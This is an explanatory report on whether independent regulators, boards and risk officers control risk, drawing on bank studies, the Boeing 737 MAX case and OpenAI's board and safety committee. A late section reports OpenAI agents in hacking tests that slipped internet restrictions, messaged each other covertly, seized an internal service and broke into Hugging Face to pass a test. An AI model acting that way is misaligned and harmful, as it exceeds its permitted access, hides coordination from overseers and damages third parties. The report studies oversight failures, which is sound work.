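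The pattern held after adjusting for differences between countries, where the share of appointees with ties to a governing party ranged from zero in Denmark and Finland to half in Austria. With everything else at typical values, the chance that an appointee had such ties rose from 3% at agencies with no formal independence to 26% at the most independent ones. Ennser-Jedenastik interprets this to mean that politicians who can no longer give an agency orders have more reason to put a like-minded person in charge of it. The odds of a party appointment were nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts, which fits this explanation.

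Ingold, Varone and Stokman (2013), in *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies*, studied ComCom, the Swiss telecoms regulator, by asking the organisations around it who influenced whom. They surveyed 31 organisations, including ministries, operators and other regulators, and 25 answered. Each named the organisations that affected its decisions and those whose decisions it affected, and picked the three most important organisations in the field. An organisation's reputation score is the share of respondents who picked it.

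In the paper's example, Agency A has a reputation of 0.8, and three organisations with reputations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 influence it. The four reputations total 2.1. A's own share is 0.8/2.1, or 0.38, and the other three constrain it by the remaining 0.62. The same calculation from the other organisations' side puts A's impact on them at 0.75. A's net independence is its impact minus its constraint, or 0.13.

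ComCom's impact was 1.38 and its constraint 0.84, so its network score was 0.54. Most of that came from its relations with the telecoms companies (0.47). It had slightly more influence over elected authorities than they had over it (0.10), and slightly less over other regulators than they had over it (−0.03). The Swiss competition authority, for instance, had blocked a merger of two operators that ComCom favoured. ComCom also scored 0.54 on Gilardi's index, but this is a coincidence, since the network score has no fixed upper limit and can be negative. One agency is too few to test whether law predicts practice. The measure also has a problem similar to the one Hanretty and Koop found in the legal indices, because an agency that gains power over others scores as more independent even if nobody stops interfering with it.

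### Why the studies disagree

The researchers are partly measuring different things. Hanretty and Koop study how chief executives leave office, while Ennser-Jedenastik studies how they are appointed, and a strong statute could plausibly have opposite effects on the two. If ministers can't easily remove a regulator, they have more reason to choose a friendly one. If that regulator then stays for a full term, the agency looks independent on Hanretty and Koop's measure.

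Neither proxy measures decisions directly. A party member may rule against the party, and a regulator with no political past may give in to private political pressure. Maggetti's indicators are closer to measuring regulators' daily work, but they take so much effort to collect that the sample has only 16 agencies, and classifying two or three of them differently can change the result.

The political system also affects both formal independence and independence in practice. Gilardi found that countries with many veto players give their regulators less formal independence, perhaps because policy is already hard to change there. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in such countries are more independent in practice. A simple comparison across countries can therefore hide a real benefit of the law, because having many veto players is associated with weaker statutes but more independent regulators.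 This probably helps explain why Hanretty and Koop's correlation of 0.03 becomes a clear positive effect after adjustment. A sceptic can fairly reply that an effect that depends on the choice of adjustments deserves less confidence than one that is visible without them.

Practice may also influence law. Ennser-Jedenastik points out that a country where political appointments are common has more need to reassure outsiders, and may write stronger legal guarantees of independence for that reason. The guarantees would then be correlated with politicisation without having caused it. Comparing agencies within the same country reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

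Statutes also change after an agency is founded. ComCom's index score rose from 0.51 to 0.54 because a 2006 revision of the telecoms law gave it more powers, and many of the agencies in Hanretty and Koop's sample had their statutes rewritten in the 1990s. Hanretty and Koop repeated their analysis using only data from 1990 to 2010 and got similar results. A better test would compare politicians' behaviour towards the same agencies before and after a change in the law.

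### Does independence improve results?

Even if legal independence does make regulators freer, they may not do a better job. Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested this on the national competition agencies of EU member states from 1993 to 2009. These agencies enforce very similar rules but differ widely in formal independence, so they are useful to compare.

Guidi's study used two economic outcomes, foreign direct investment and consumer prices, rather than counts of investigations and rulings. Agencies differ in whether they record a complaint that they close almost at once as an investigation, and one ruling against a multinational can matter more than twenty against small firms.

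The investment indicator is based on the idea that a foreign company will hesitate to enter a market if it suspects that the authorities will be lenient with its domestic rivals. A government's promise to be fair is hard to believe because those rivals employ voters. The promise is more believable if ministers do not control the agency, so countries with more independent agencies should attract more investment. The reasoning for the price indicator is that stricter enforcement should lower prices by leaving companies less room to overcharge. Guidi found that formal independence had no significant effect on investment or prices.

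This result counts against the idea that legal independence transforms enforcement, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. Investment and prices are only indirectly related to the agency's daily work. Investment also depends on taxes, wages and market size, and prices depend on energy costs and monetary policy. A statute's effect can also shrink at each step between the law and these outcomes.

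A rough calculation shows that an effect of formal independence on prices would be hard to detect. In Hanretty and Koop's study, a rise of one standard deviation in formal independence raises actual independence by a quarter of a standard deviation. If, for illustration, actual independence affects prices equally strongly, the same rise in formal independence changes prices by 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small with the usual 5% test, a researcher needs about (2.80/0.0625)² ≈ 2,000 independent observations. Twenty-seven countries over 17 years provide at most 459, and successive years in one country are far from independent.

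The effects of independence are easier to test in central banks, because they have a clear target and an instrument that acts on it fairly directly. According to Ennser-Jedenastik, inflation tends to be lower where central banks are more independent, although the effect depends on which countries and years researchers include. Hanretty and Koop call the evidence inconclusive. If the benefits of independence are hard to establish for inflation, clear statistical evidence of them is unlikely for rare disasters.

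Gilardi and Maggetti describe an indirect test in which Maggetti used newspaper coverage from 2006 and 2007 to assess two competition authorities. Journalists rated the British authority as credible but inefficient. The Swiss authority was independent of politicians but still lacked credibility in the press, apparently because people did not see it as independent of industry. Press opinion is only a loose guide to performance, and two cases prove little, but most of the statistical work leaves out the danger seen in the Swiss case, that a regulator independent of politicians may not be independent of industry.

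### What carries over to AI regulators

Nearly all this evidence concerns independence from politicians. For an AI regulator, independence from developers matters at least as much, and a rule that increases one may reduce the other. The clearest example is funding, where Gilardi's index gives an agency 1 point if its money comes from fees on the regulated industry and 0 if it comes from the government. Fees can protect an agency from a minister who wants to cut its budget, but a regulator that depends on fees from a handful of very large developers may be in a weaker position to regulate them. The index also covers whether the agency's head may hold another government post, but not whether the head may own shares in a regulated company or work for one afterwards. An AI regulator could therefore score highly and still be close to the industry.

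Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that independence from politicians and independence from regulated companies may trade off: "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters." An agency under firm political control should be harder for companies to capture. ComCom fits this pattern, since it was much more independent of the operators than of elected authorities. On this view, the EU AI Office's position inside the European Commission is a smaller handicap than a low index score would imply. The argument fails if politicians and developers want the same thing. For example, a government eager for AI investment may press its regulator to be lenient.

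Gilardi's explanation of why governments grant regulators independence probably applies to AI. Governments grant the most independence where investors demand reassurance and less where the aim is to protect the public, and regulating AI risks is closer to regulating food safety than telephone networks. AI regulators will therefore tend to start with weaker legal protection than the utility regulators that make up most of the success stories. There are exceptions to this pattern, since Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 for legal independence and Spain's electricity regulator only 0.44.

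These studies' methods may be more useful for AI than their findings. Maggetti's indicators of independence from industry include job moves, contacts, whether the budget is adequate and board members' outside work, and researchers could collect data on all of these for an AI regulator today. Ingold and colleagues needed only 25 completed questionnaires to map the influences on ComCom. A similar survey of developers, ministries and regulators could show whose views affect an AI regulator's decisions without waiting for an accident.

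This research applies less directly to company boards and trusts, where a chief executive or an investor takes the politician's place and a charter replaces the statute. Two findings still seem relevant. In Hanretty and Koop's study, the general rule of law mattered more for a regulator's independence than the regulator's own statute did. For a company, the nearest equivalent to the rule of law may be whether a court or an attorney general is willing to enforce the charter. And if ministers respond to strong agencies by choosing friendlier heads, company founders may do the same with strong boards. None of these studies covered companies, but the pattern of party appointments is a good reason to look at who picks a board's members as well as what powers the board has.

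## Do independent boards and risk committees control risk better in other industries?

Boards are easier to study than regulators because there are thousands of listed companies, and all of them publish their directors' names. Most research is about independent directors, who do not work for the company and, under stricter definitions, have no family or business ties to its managers. On average, they have made little visible difference to company results. There is somewhat better evidence, mostly from banks, that a company takes fewer extreme risks when its risk officer has high standing and the directors who oversee risk know the business and meet often.

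### Independent directors and company results

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) found no sign, in a large sample of American public companies, that more independent boards led to better results. If anything, companies with very large majorities of independent directors did slightly worse. Many investors believe such boards are good for a company because independent directors can monitor the managers without fearing for their jobs. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had eleven independent directors on a board of fourteen.

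In *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) surveyed the research and concluded that a board's composition is unrelated to the company's performance. It is correlated, however, with some of the board's decisions, such as replacing the chief executive, buying other companies and setting executives' pay.

The pattern may also depend on the period. From 2003 to 2007, after new US rules pushed companies towards independent boards, companies with more independent directors had better operating results. A formally independent director may also not be independent in practice. In a British survey from 2003, almost half of the non-executive directors said they got the job through personal contacts.

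### Companies choose their own boards

These correlations are hard to interpret because nobody assigns boards to companies at random. According to Hermalin and Weisbach, boards change with the chief executive's bargaining power relative to the existing directors, and poor results are one cause of these changes. A successful chief executive can insist on friendly directors, but may have to accept stricter ones if the company gets into trouble.

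This can make a useful board look harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 sound companies would each lose $10 million a year through bad risks and 100 troubled companies would each lose $30 million. An independent board cuts these losses by a fifth, to $8 million and $24 million. Only 20 of the sound companies have independent boards, but 80 of the troubled ones do. The average losses are then:

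- with an independent board: (20 × 8 + 80 × 24) / 100 = $20.8 million
- without one: (80 × 10 + 20 × 30) / 100 = $14 million

Independent boards look about 50% worse, even though each one reduced its company's losses. The error can also make independent boards look better than they are. If cautious companies are more likely to appoint independent directors, the directors will get credit for caution the companies already had.

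A law that forces companies to change their boards avoids part of this problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes a study of US companies required to have independent boards by rules introduced after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Some had to bring in new directors. Others serve as a placebo group because they complied without changing anyone, as the rules' definition of independence reclassified directors they already had. Even so, clean evidence on the effect of requiring independent boards is "limited and contested", according to the study's author.

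### Outside directors in the financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a better test of risk oversight than ordinary profits are. It hit most banks at about the same time, and researchers could measure each bank's governance as it was before the crisis.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, insurers and brokers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They recorded each firm's share of independent directors in December 2006, counting anyone who was not a full-time employee as independent, and measured the change in its share price from January 2007 to September 2008. The average firm lost 29% of its value. After adjustment for industry, size, debt and earlier returns, firms with a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher than others in the same country had returns about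 four percentage points lower on average. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is wide, from less than one point to about seven.

Erkens and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that independent directors had encouraged managers to take more risk before the crisis to raise shareholders' returns. They found no significant relationship between board independence and a firm's estimated probability of default or the volatility of its shares. Firms with more institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, did take more risk.

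The second explanation was that independent directors pressed managers to raise new capital once the crisis had started. Fifty-seven of the firms did so, and those with more independent boards raised more. Selling shares at a very low price is expensive for existing shareholders, but it makes the firm less likely to go bankrupt. When firms announced these sales, their shares fell by about 2% relative to the market. The cost of insuring their debt also fell, which means lenders considered them safer. Without the 57 firms, the relationship between independent boards and poor returns was no longer significant. The firms that raised capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis, although the evidence for this is weaker.

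The independent directors may therefore have done what the public would have wanted. A bank's collapse hurts depositors, taxpayers and other banks, and Erkens and colleagues point out that shareholders don't take this harm into account. A board that protected these groups at its shareholders' expense would score badly on the study's measure.

Other results on outside directors are more favourable. Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian found in 2010 that, among about 300 US banks, those with more independent boards did better in the crisis. Financial institutions in the G8 countries also did better if their audit and risk committees were more independent. Overall, the evidence is mixed and doesn't support using the share of outside directors as a measure of how well a board controls risk.

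### The standing of the risk officer

A chief risk officer is the executive who keeps track of risks across a whole bank, from its mortgages to its trading. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much weight this person carried at 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the American banking system. They combined six facts from company filings into an index:

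- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- his or her pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of the six items that varies most between banks. Like Hanretty and Koop's model for regulators, it has the limitation of favouring items that tend to occur together.

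Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk, the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The typical loss was 4.7%. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years. A rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was followed by 13% less tail risk, which would reduce a typical loss on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. That reduction is useful but would be unlikely to save a bank close to collapse. The index did not predict how many risky mortgage securities a bank held once the analysis accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

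Banks with powerful risk officers may take less risk only because cautious banks both appoint such officers and avoid dangerous investments. Comparing a bank with itself removes permanent differences in caution, but a bank can also become more cautious over time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at other banks, many of which had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian financial crisis and a change in US banking law. The average improvement among other banks of similar size helped predict a bank's own index in later years, and the predicted part of the index was still associated with lower tail risk. This method assumes that the other banks' reforms had no separate connection with the bank's risks, which is debatable because banks of similar size often have similar businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that changes in caution explain some but not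 all of the relationship.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found details of the risk officer's reporting line for 85 of the larger banks in a sample of 372 US banks. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of the 85 and to the chief executive at six. From July 2007 to December 2008, after adjustment for other differences, shares of the banks where the risk officer reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more than those of banks with neither arrangement, while shares of the banks where the risk officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less.

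These differences are huge, but they come from only thirteen banks, so one bank that did unusually well or badly in the crisis could considerably change its group's average. Aebi and colleagues also say they had no valid statistical method for ruling out unmeasured differences between the banks. The result is a reason to take reporting lines seriously, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

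Simply having a risk committee did not help. In one of the paper's main estimates, having a committee was associated with a return 30.7 points lower, and each meeting that year with a return 4.8 points higher. For a committee that met four times a year, which was about average, the combined difference is −30.7 + 4 × 4.8 = −11.5 points. It only becomes positive at seven meetings. A committee that rarely meets is unlikely to have made returns that much lower, so the negative figure may mean that banks with riskier businesses were more likely to set one up. The number of meetings may also reflect how seriously a bank already took its risks.

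| Study | Banks or firms | Feature of oversight | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erkens and colleagues | 296 in 30 countries | Share of non-executive directors | More outsiders, lower share returns | Raising capital hurts shareholders but protects others |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 in the US | Risk officer's standing and quality of the risk committee | Higher index, smaller losses on the worst days | Increasing caution could explain part of both |
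| Aebi and colleagues | 85 in the US | Risk officer's reporting line | Much higher returns if the officer reported to the board | Only 13 banks in the two groups of interest |

### Why the risk officer might matter more

Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from its managers, while a risk officer works there every day. Traders can change a bank's risks between quarterly board meetings. According to Aebi and colleagues, before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. That person's warnings could easily stop with the executives whose plans they threatened. A risk officer who reports to the board can bypass a chief executive who is mainly interested in growth.

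Incentives also differ. Traders and executives can earn large bonuses from risks that pay off in most years and cause a disaster in a few. A risk officer with high rank and pay is in a better position to refuse those risks. Ellul and Yerramilli cite supporting evidence from a study of mortgage lenders, which found that loans defaulted less often at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Outside directors may be independent of managers but still answer to shareholders, who may want the bank to take more risk.

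There is also a statistical reason. Only three of the 372 banks lacked a majority of independent directors, so comparing banks by their share of independent directors mostly means comparing banks with large majorities to banks with even larger ones. The position of risk officers varied much more among the banks.

The board also matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, the committee's experience and activity mainly accounted for the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis, while the officer's pay mainly accounted for the higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part of the index was significantly related to tail risk on its own. This is likely because the officer and the committee depend on each other, since a warning is useless if no director has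 the time or knowledge to understand it. Independent directors may also help indirectly, because banks with more of them tended to have stronger risk management.

Expertise across the whole board is less clearly helpful. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance did no better in the crisis, and in some of their estimates did worse. They cite another study that linked such directors to more risk-taking and better results before the crisis, but worse results during it. People who understand a risky business may be more willing to expand it, so a board needs some experts whose job is to look for what could go wrong.

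### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's board consisted almost entirely of outside directors, and its regulator could ground its aircraft. In October 2018, one of Boeing's new 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

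Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) sets out their allegations. The board had an audit committee that dealt with risk, but no committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The directors did not discuss safety regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers told the board about safety when they chose to, and most of what they reported was favourable. Some managers had seen warning signs that never reached the directors.

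Under Delaware law, directors have a duty to monitor the company, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. According to LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a reasonable system for reporting the most critical risks, or by having a system and consciously ignoring its warnings. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the court ruled shareholders had adequately alleged both that Boeing's board had no safety oversight mechanisms before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the first crash and the second.

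The court decided only that the case against Boeing's directors could go ahead, and at that stage it had to accept the shareholders' account. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that the court dismissed the claims against the company's officers. The parties later settled, so no court ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty.

The duty also sets a low standard. The judge called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff to win on, according to Mondaq (2021). A board that makes a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and pays attention to it will usually be safe, even if a better board would have prevented the accident. The duty does give directors a strong reason to keep records. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reports that if the documents Boeing had produced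 lacked evidence in the directors' favour, the court was willing to infer that no such evidence existed. Directors could respond by discussing safety properly, or merely by making sure that the minutes mention it.

Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had much stronger formal powers than Boeing's shareholders did. No new airliner can carry passengers in the United States without FAA certification. But US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing's staff did much of the work on the 737 MAX. Delegation is reasonable because the manufacturer has far more engineers and knows the aircraft better, but it also meant that the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed in the design.

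While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change, so the officials responsible for training requirements lacked information they needed. The FAA had the authority to act at every stage, but it left the plane flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, when many other countries had already done so.

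### How far banks and aircraft resemble AI

The bank studies suggest that an AI developer's head of safety should be able to report directly to the directors who oversee safety. Those directors could also decide that person's pay and dismissal, so that the chief executive could not punish an unwelcome warning. The evidence is only suggestive, but the change would be easy to make. The studies also give outsiders a reason to ask how often a safety committee meets and whether its members understand the models, rather than count independent directors.

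Boeing's case supports requiring managers to report serious safety problems to the board. Without such a rule, even a board with the power to stop a product, as OpenAI's has, may hear only what managers choose to tell it. A serious incident also may not lead a company to reform itself. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the banks with the largest losses on their worst days in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management in the following years more than other banks did.

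We can infer very little about AI from the size of the effects in banks. Most of the results concern share prices, and an AI developer can cause serious harm to other people without its shareholders losing much. Erkens and colleagues' results show that shareholders and outsiders can even have opposing interests. If a safety committee prevents an accident by delaying a profitable model, the developer's investors may see only the cost of the delay.

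Banks also have government supervisors, who can inspect their books and require them to hold more capital. All the US banks in these studies were supervised this way, so the results show what a stronger risk officer adds to a supervised company. At an AI developer with little outside supervision, the same officer might matter more, because nobody else is checking the company's risks, or less, because managers could ignore the officer without fearing a regulator. Banks also have decades of data on loans and market losses, while an AI safety officer has to warn about failures that may never have happened before.

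Delaware's duty to monitor applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both incorporated there. A court could plausibly treat model safety as critical to an AI developer's business, as one did with aircraft safety at Boeing. But such lawsuits are brought on the company's behalf, usually by shareholders, to recover the company's own losses. Someone harmed by an AI model would need a different legal claim.

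The FAA's experience may be the most relevant to AI regulators, which have small staffs and will often have to rely on tests that developers run on their own models. Delegating the testing can be reasonable, but a regulator then needs to check some of the results itself and require developers to report any important change they make to a model after testing it.

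## What has OpenAI's nonprofit board done with its formal powers?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its strongest power once, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It reinstated him within five days. Its Safety and Security Committee has had more success with a smaller power, formally requesting a delay to a model twice. But no public evidence shows that the committee knew about the warning signs before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, or that it ordered the pauses that followed.

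### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members and full control of the company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

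Hardly anyone disputed the board's right to fire Altman, but OpenAI's staff and its main investor, Microsoft, could make the decision unworkable. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's departure endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with hardly any staff to govern. They agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

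The directors also lacked reliable information. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and the company. He said that, at the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Most of the evidence in it came from one colleague, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of the accusations with the people involved. The board had the power to dismiss anyone, but it had to rely on these two executives for its case against Altman.

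Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The secrecy protected the plan but left the staff and Microsoft unprepared. Microsoft heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience.

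In its account, OpenAI puts more of the blame on the directors. After Altman's return, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down and that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct did not require his removal. They found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. They added that the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

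These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even if no current product is dangerous, a board can reasonably worry about a chief executive whose statements it doesn't trust, because it will need those statements to judge the next product. The criticism of the process is harder to answer. If the directors had documented their reasons and sounded out Microsoft first, they might have kept more support, or found out in advance that they couldn't.

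### How the safety committee got its powers

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the board dismissed Altman. The committee was weak at first because it could only make recommendations to the full board, and six of its nine original members worked for the company they were reviewing. These six were Altman, who was one of its four directors, and five senior employees. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safeguards, although the company had already begun training its next major model.

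Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. By late 2025 the committee had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run US Cyber Command, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The committee could ask OpenAI to hold back a model until the company made particular fixes.

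The attorneys general of California and Delaware then turned these powers into formal commitments. Both were reviewing OpenAI's plan to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation because it affected a charity's assets. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that his investigation had taken a year and a half and secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

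The agreements set out the committee's powers described earlier, including the power to halt a release. They also require the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before it changes the mission, merges, sells major assets or creates new shares that elect directors. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and its leaders must meet with them regularly. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

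Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. More importantly, OpenAI had now promised two state officials that the committee would have those powers, so it could no longer quietly take them away. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that had criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments might matter a great deal or turn out to be "just the words on paper". Ten months later he co-wrote Not For Private Gain's critical report.

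### Two formal requests for a delay

For a long time, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever delayed a model. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. He had to answer under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, besides making its two formal requests, the committee had "many other times" asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

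This is the best evidence so far that the committee affects what OpenAI does. The delays caused by questions may matter more than the two formal requests, because a company that wants to launch on schedule has a reason to prepare good answers in advance.

The testimony doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A request to postpone a minor update by three days is very different from a request to hold back the company's main product for two months while a competitor launches. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays that caused them little trouble. Kolter sits on the board of a nonprofit that Musk was suing, so he had some reason to present its oversight favourably. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the dates and reasons, as *Not For Private Gain* has asked.

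### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

All the delays Kolter described were to releases, but the committee's hardest case involved models that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and another called GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, and it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models were running as agents, meaning they used software tools and took many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet, but they reached it and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test.

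OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that gives the dates of the main warning signs and some information about who noticed them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to get around its internet restrictions | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 12–13 May | Agents that were meant to work separately began leaving each other messages | Nobody, as far as is known |
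| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline |
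| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI has not named who decided this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to the break-in | Investigators, three to four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack |

OpenAI took 55 days to discover that its models had attacked another company, counting from the first sign its staff are known to have seen. It had clear chances to stop on 27 June, when it could have ended the test, and after 5 July, when it could have kept the hacking tests switched off until it understood how agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

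The public record doesn't show when the committee heard about any of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages by early July, so probably nobody had explained it to the directors. But the responders knew on 5 July that someone else had controlled an internal system. Restarting the tests two days later was the kind of safety decision the committee could have reviewed if someone had asked it to or it had known to ask about it.

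Outsiders can't judge the committee in this case on four of the five tests proposed earlier for oversight bodies. They don't know whether it was told about the problem, how soon, whether it made a decision, or whether the company complied. The fifth test is whether the problem recurred, and it did in September, when a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access.

In the committee's defence, part-time directors can't read every security alert, and OpenAI's own specialists misjudged these. A fairer question is whether OpenAI had a rule about which incidents its staff had to report to the committee. Boeing's shareholders complained that the company had no such rule for aircraft safety. More than two dozen members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Altman on 10 August asking, among many other things, what protocols OpenAI has for when staff must report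 such an incident to leadership, and whether those protocols had been followed.

OpenAI has said that its safety committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. Safety committees normally do this, but part of what needs investigating here is what the committee itself knew. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate assessment for OpenAI, but it covered the models' behaviour, so it could not establish what the directors had known.

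### The critics' case

In September 2026, *Not For Private Gain* assessed OpenAI's compliance with each of the agreements' 20 main commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumably compliant on eight where outsiders had little information, and potentially noncompliant on three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

Of the five commitments that OpenAI had clearly kept, OpenAI can satisfy four mostly on paper. These cover where its headquarters are, who holds the controlling shares, what its mission is, and whether it still publishes its charter. The fifth is the committee's power to require delays, for which the evidence is Kolter's testimony. The three doubtful commitments concern practice: whether the company's directors put safety ahead of profit, whether the nonprofit has enough resources, and whether most directors are really independent.

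The resources problem shows in the nonprofit's staffing. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. It had hired people to run its grant programmes, but apparently nobody to support the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked about safety researchers, whom the nonprofit doesn't necessarily need. But the committee does need people who can check the company's test results, and the nonprofit Taylor described would have little reason to employ them.

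The boards also overlap heavily. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, counts 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also sit on the commercial board. A director on both may hear about a product's sales prospects at one meeting and have to judge the company's safety at another. A reasonable reply is that the two roles don't conflict on paper, because safety decisions must follow the mission alone, and that someone who sits on both boards will know more about the business.

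The reply holds only if directors can set their other interests aside. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from Musk's lawsuit showed that D'Angelo, a founding member of the committee, personally owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision about safety, but a bank would probably not want members of its risk committee to have them.

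Another criticism is that the rules the committee is supposed to oversee are out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities make a model dangerous and what the company must do about them. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it since April 2025. The framework still didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also lacked safeguards for models at the "critical" level, the most dangerous one. OpenAI had planned to add these before any model reached that level, but it classified a model called Astra as critical for hacking before adding them.

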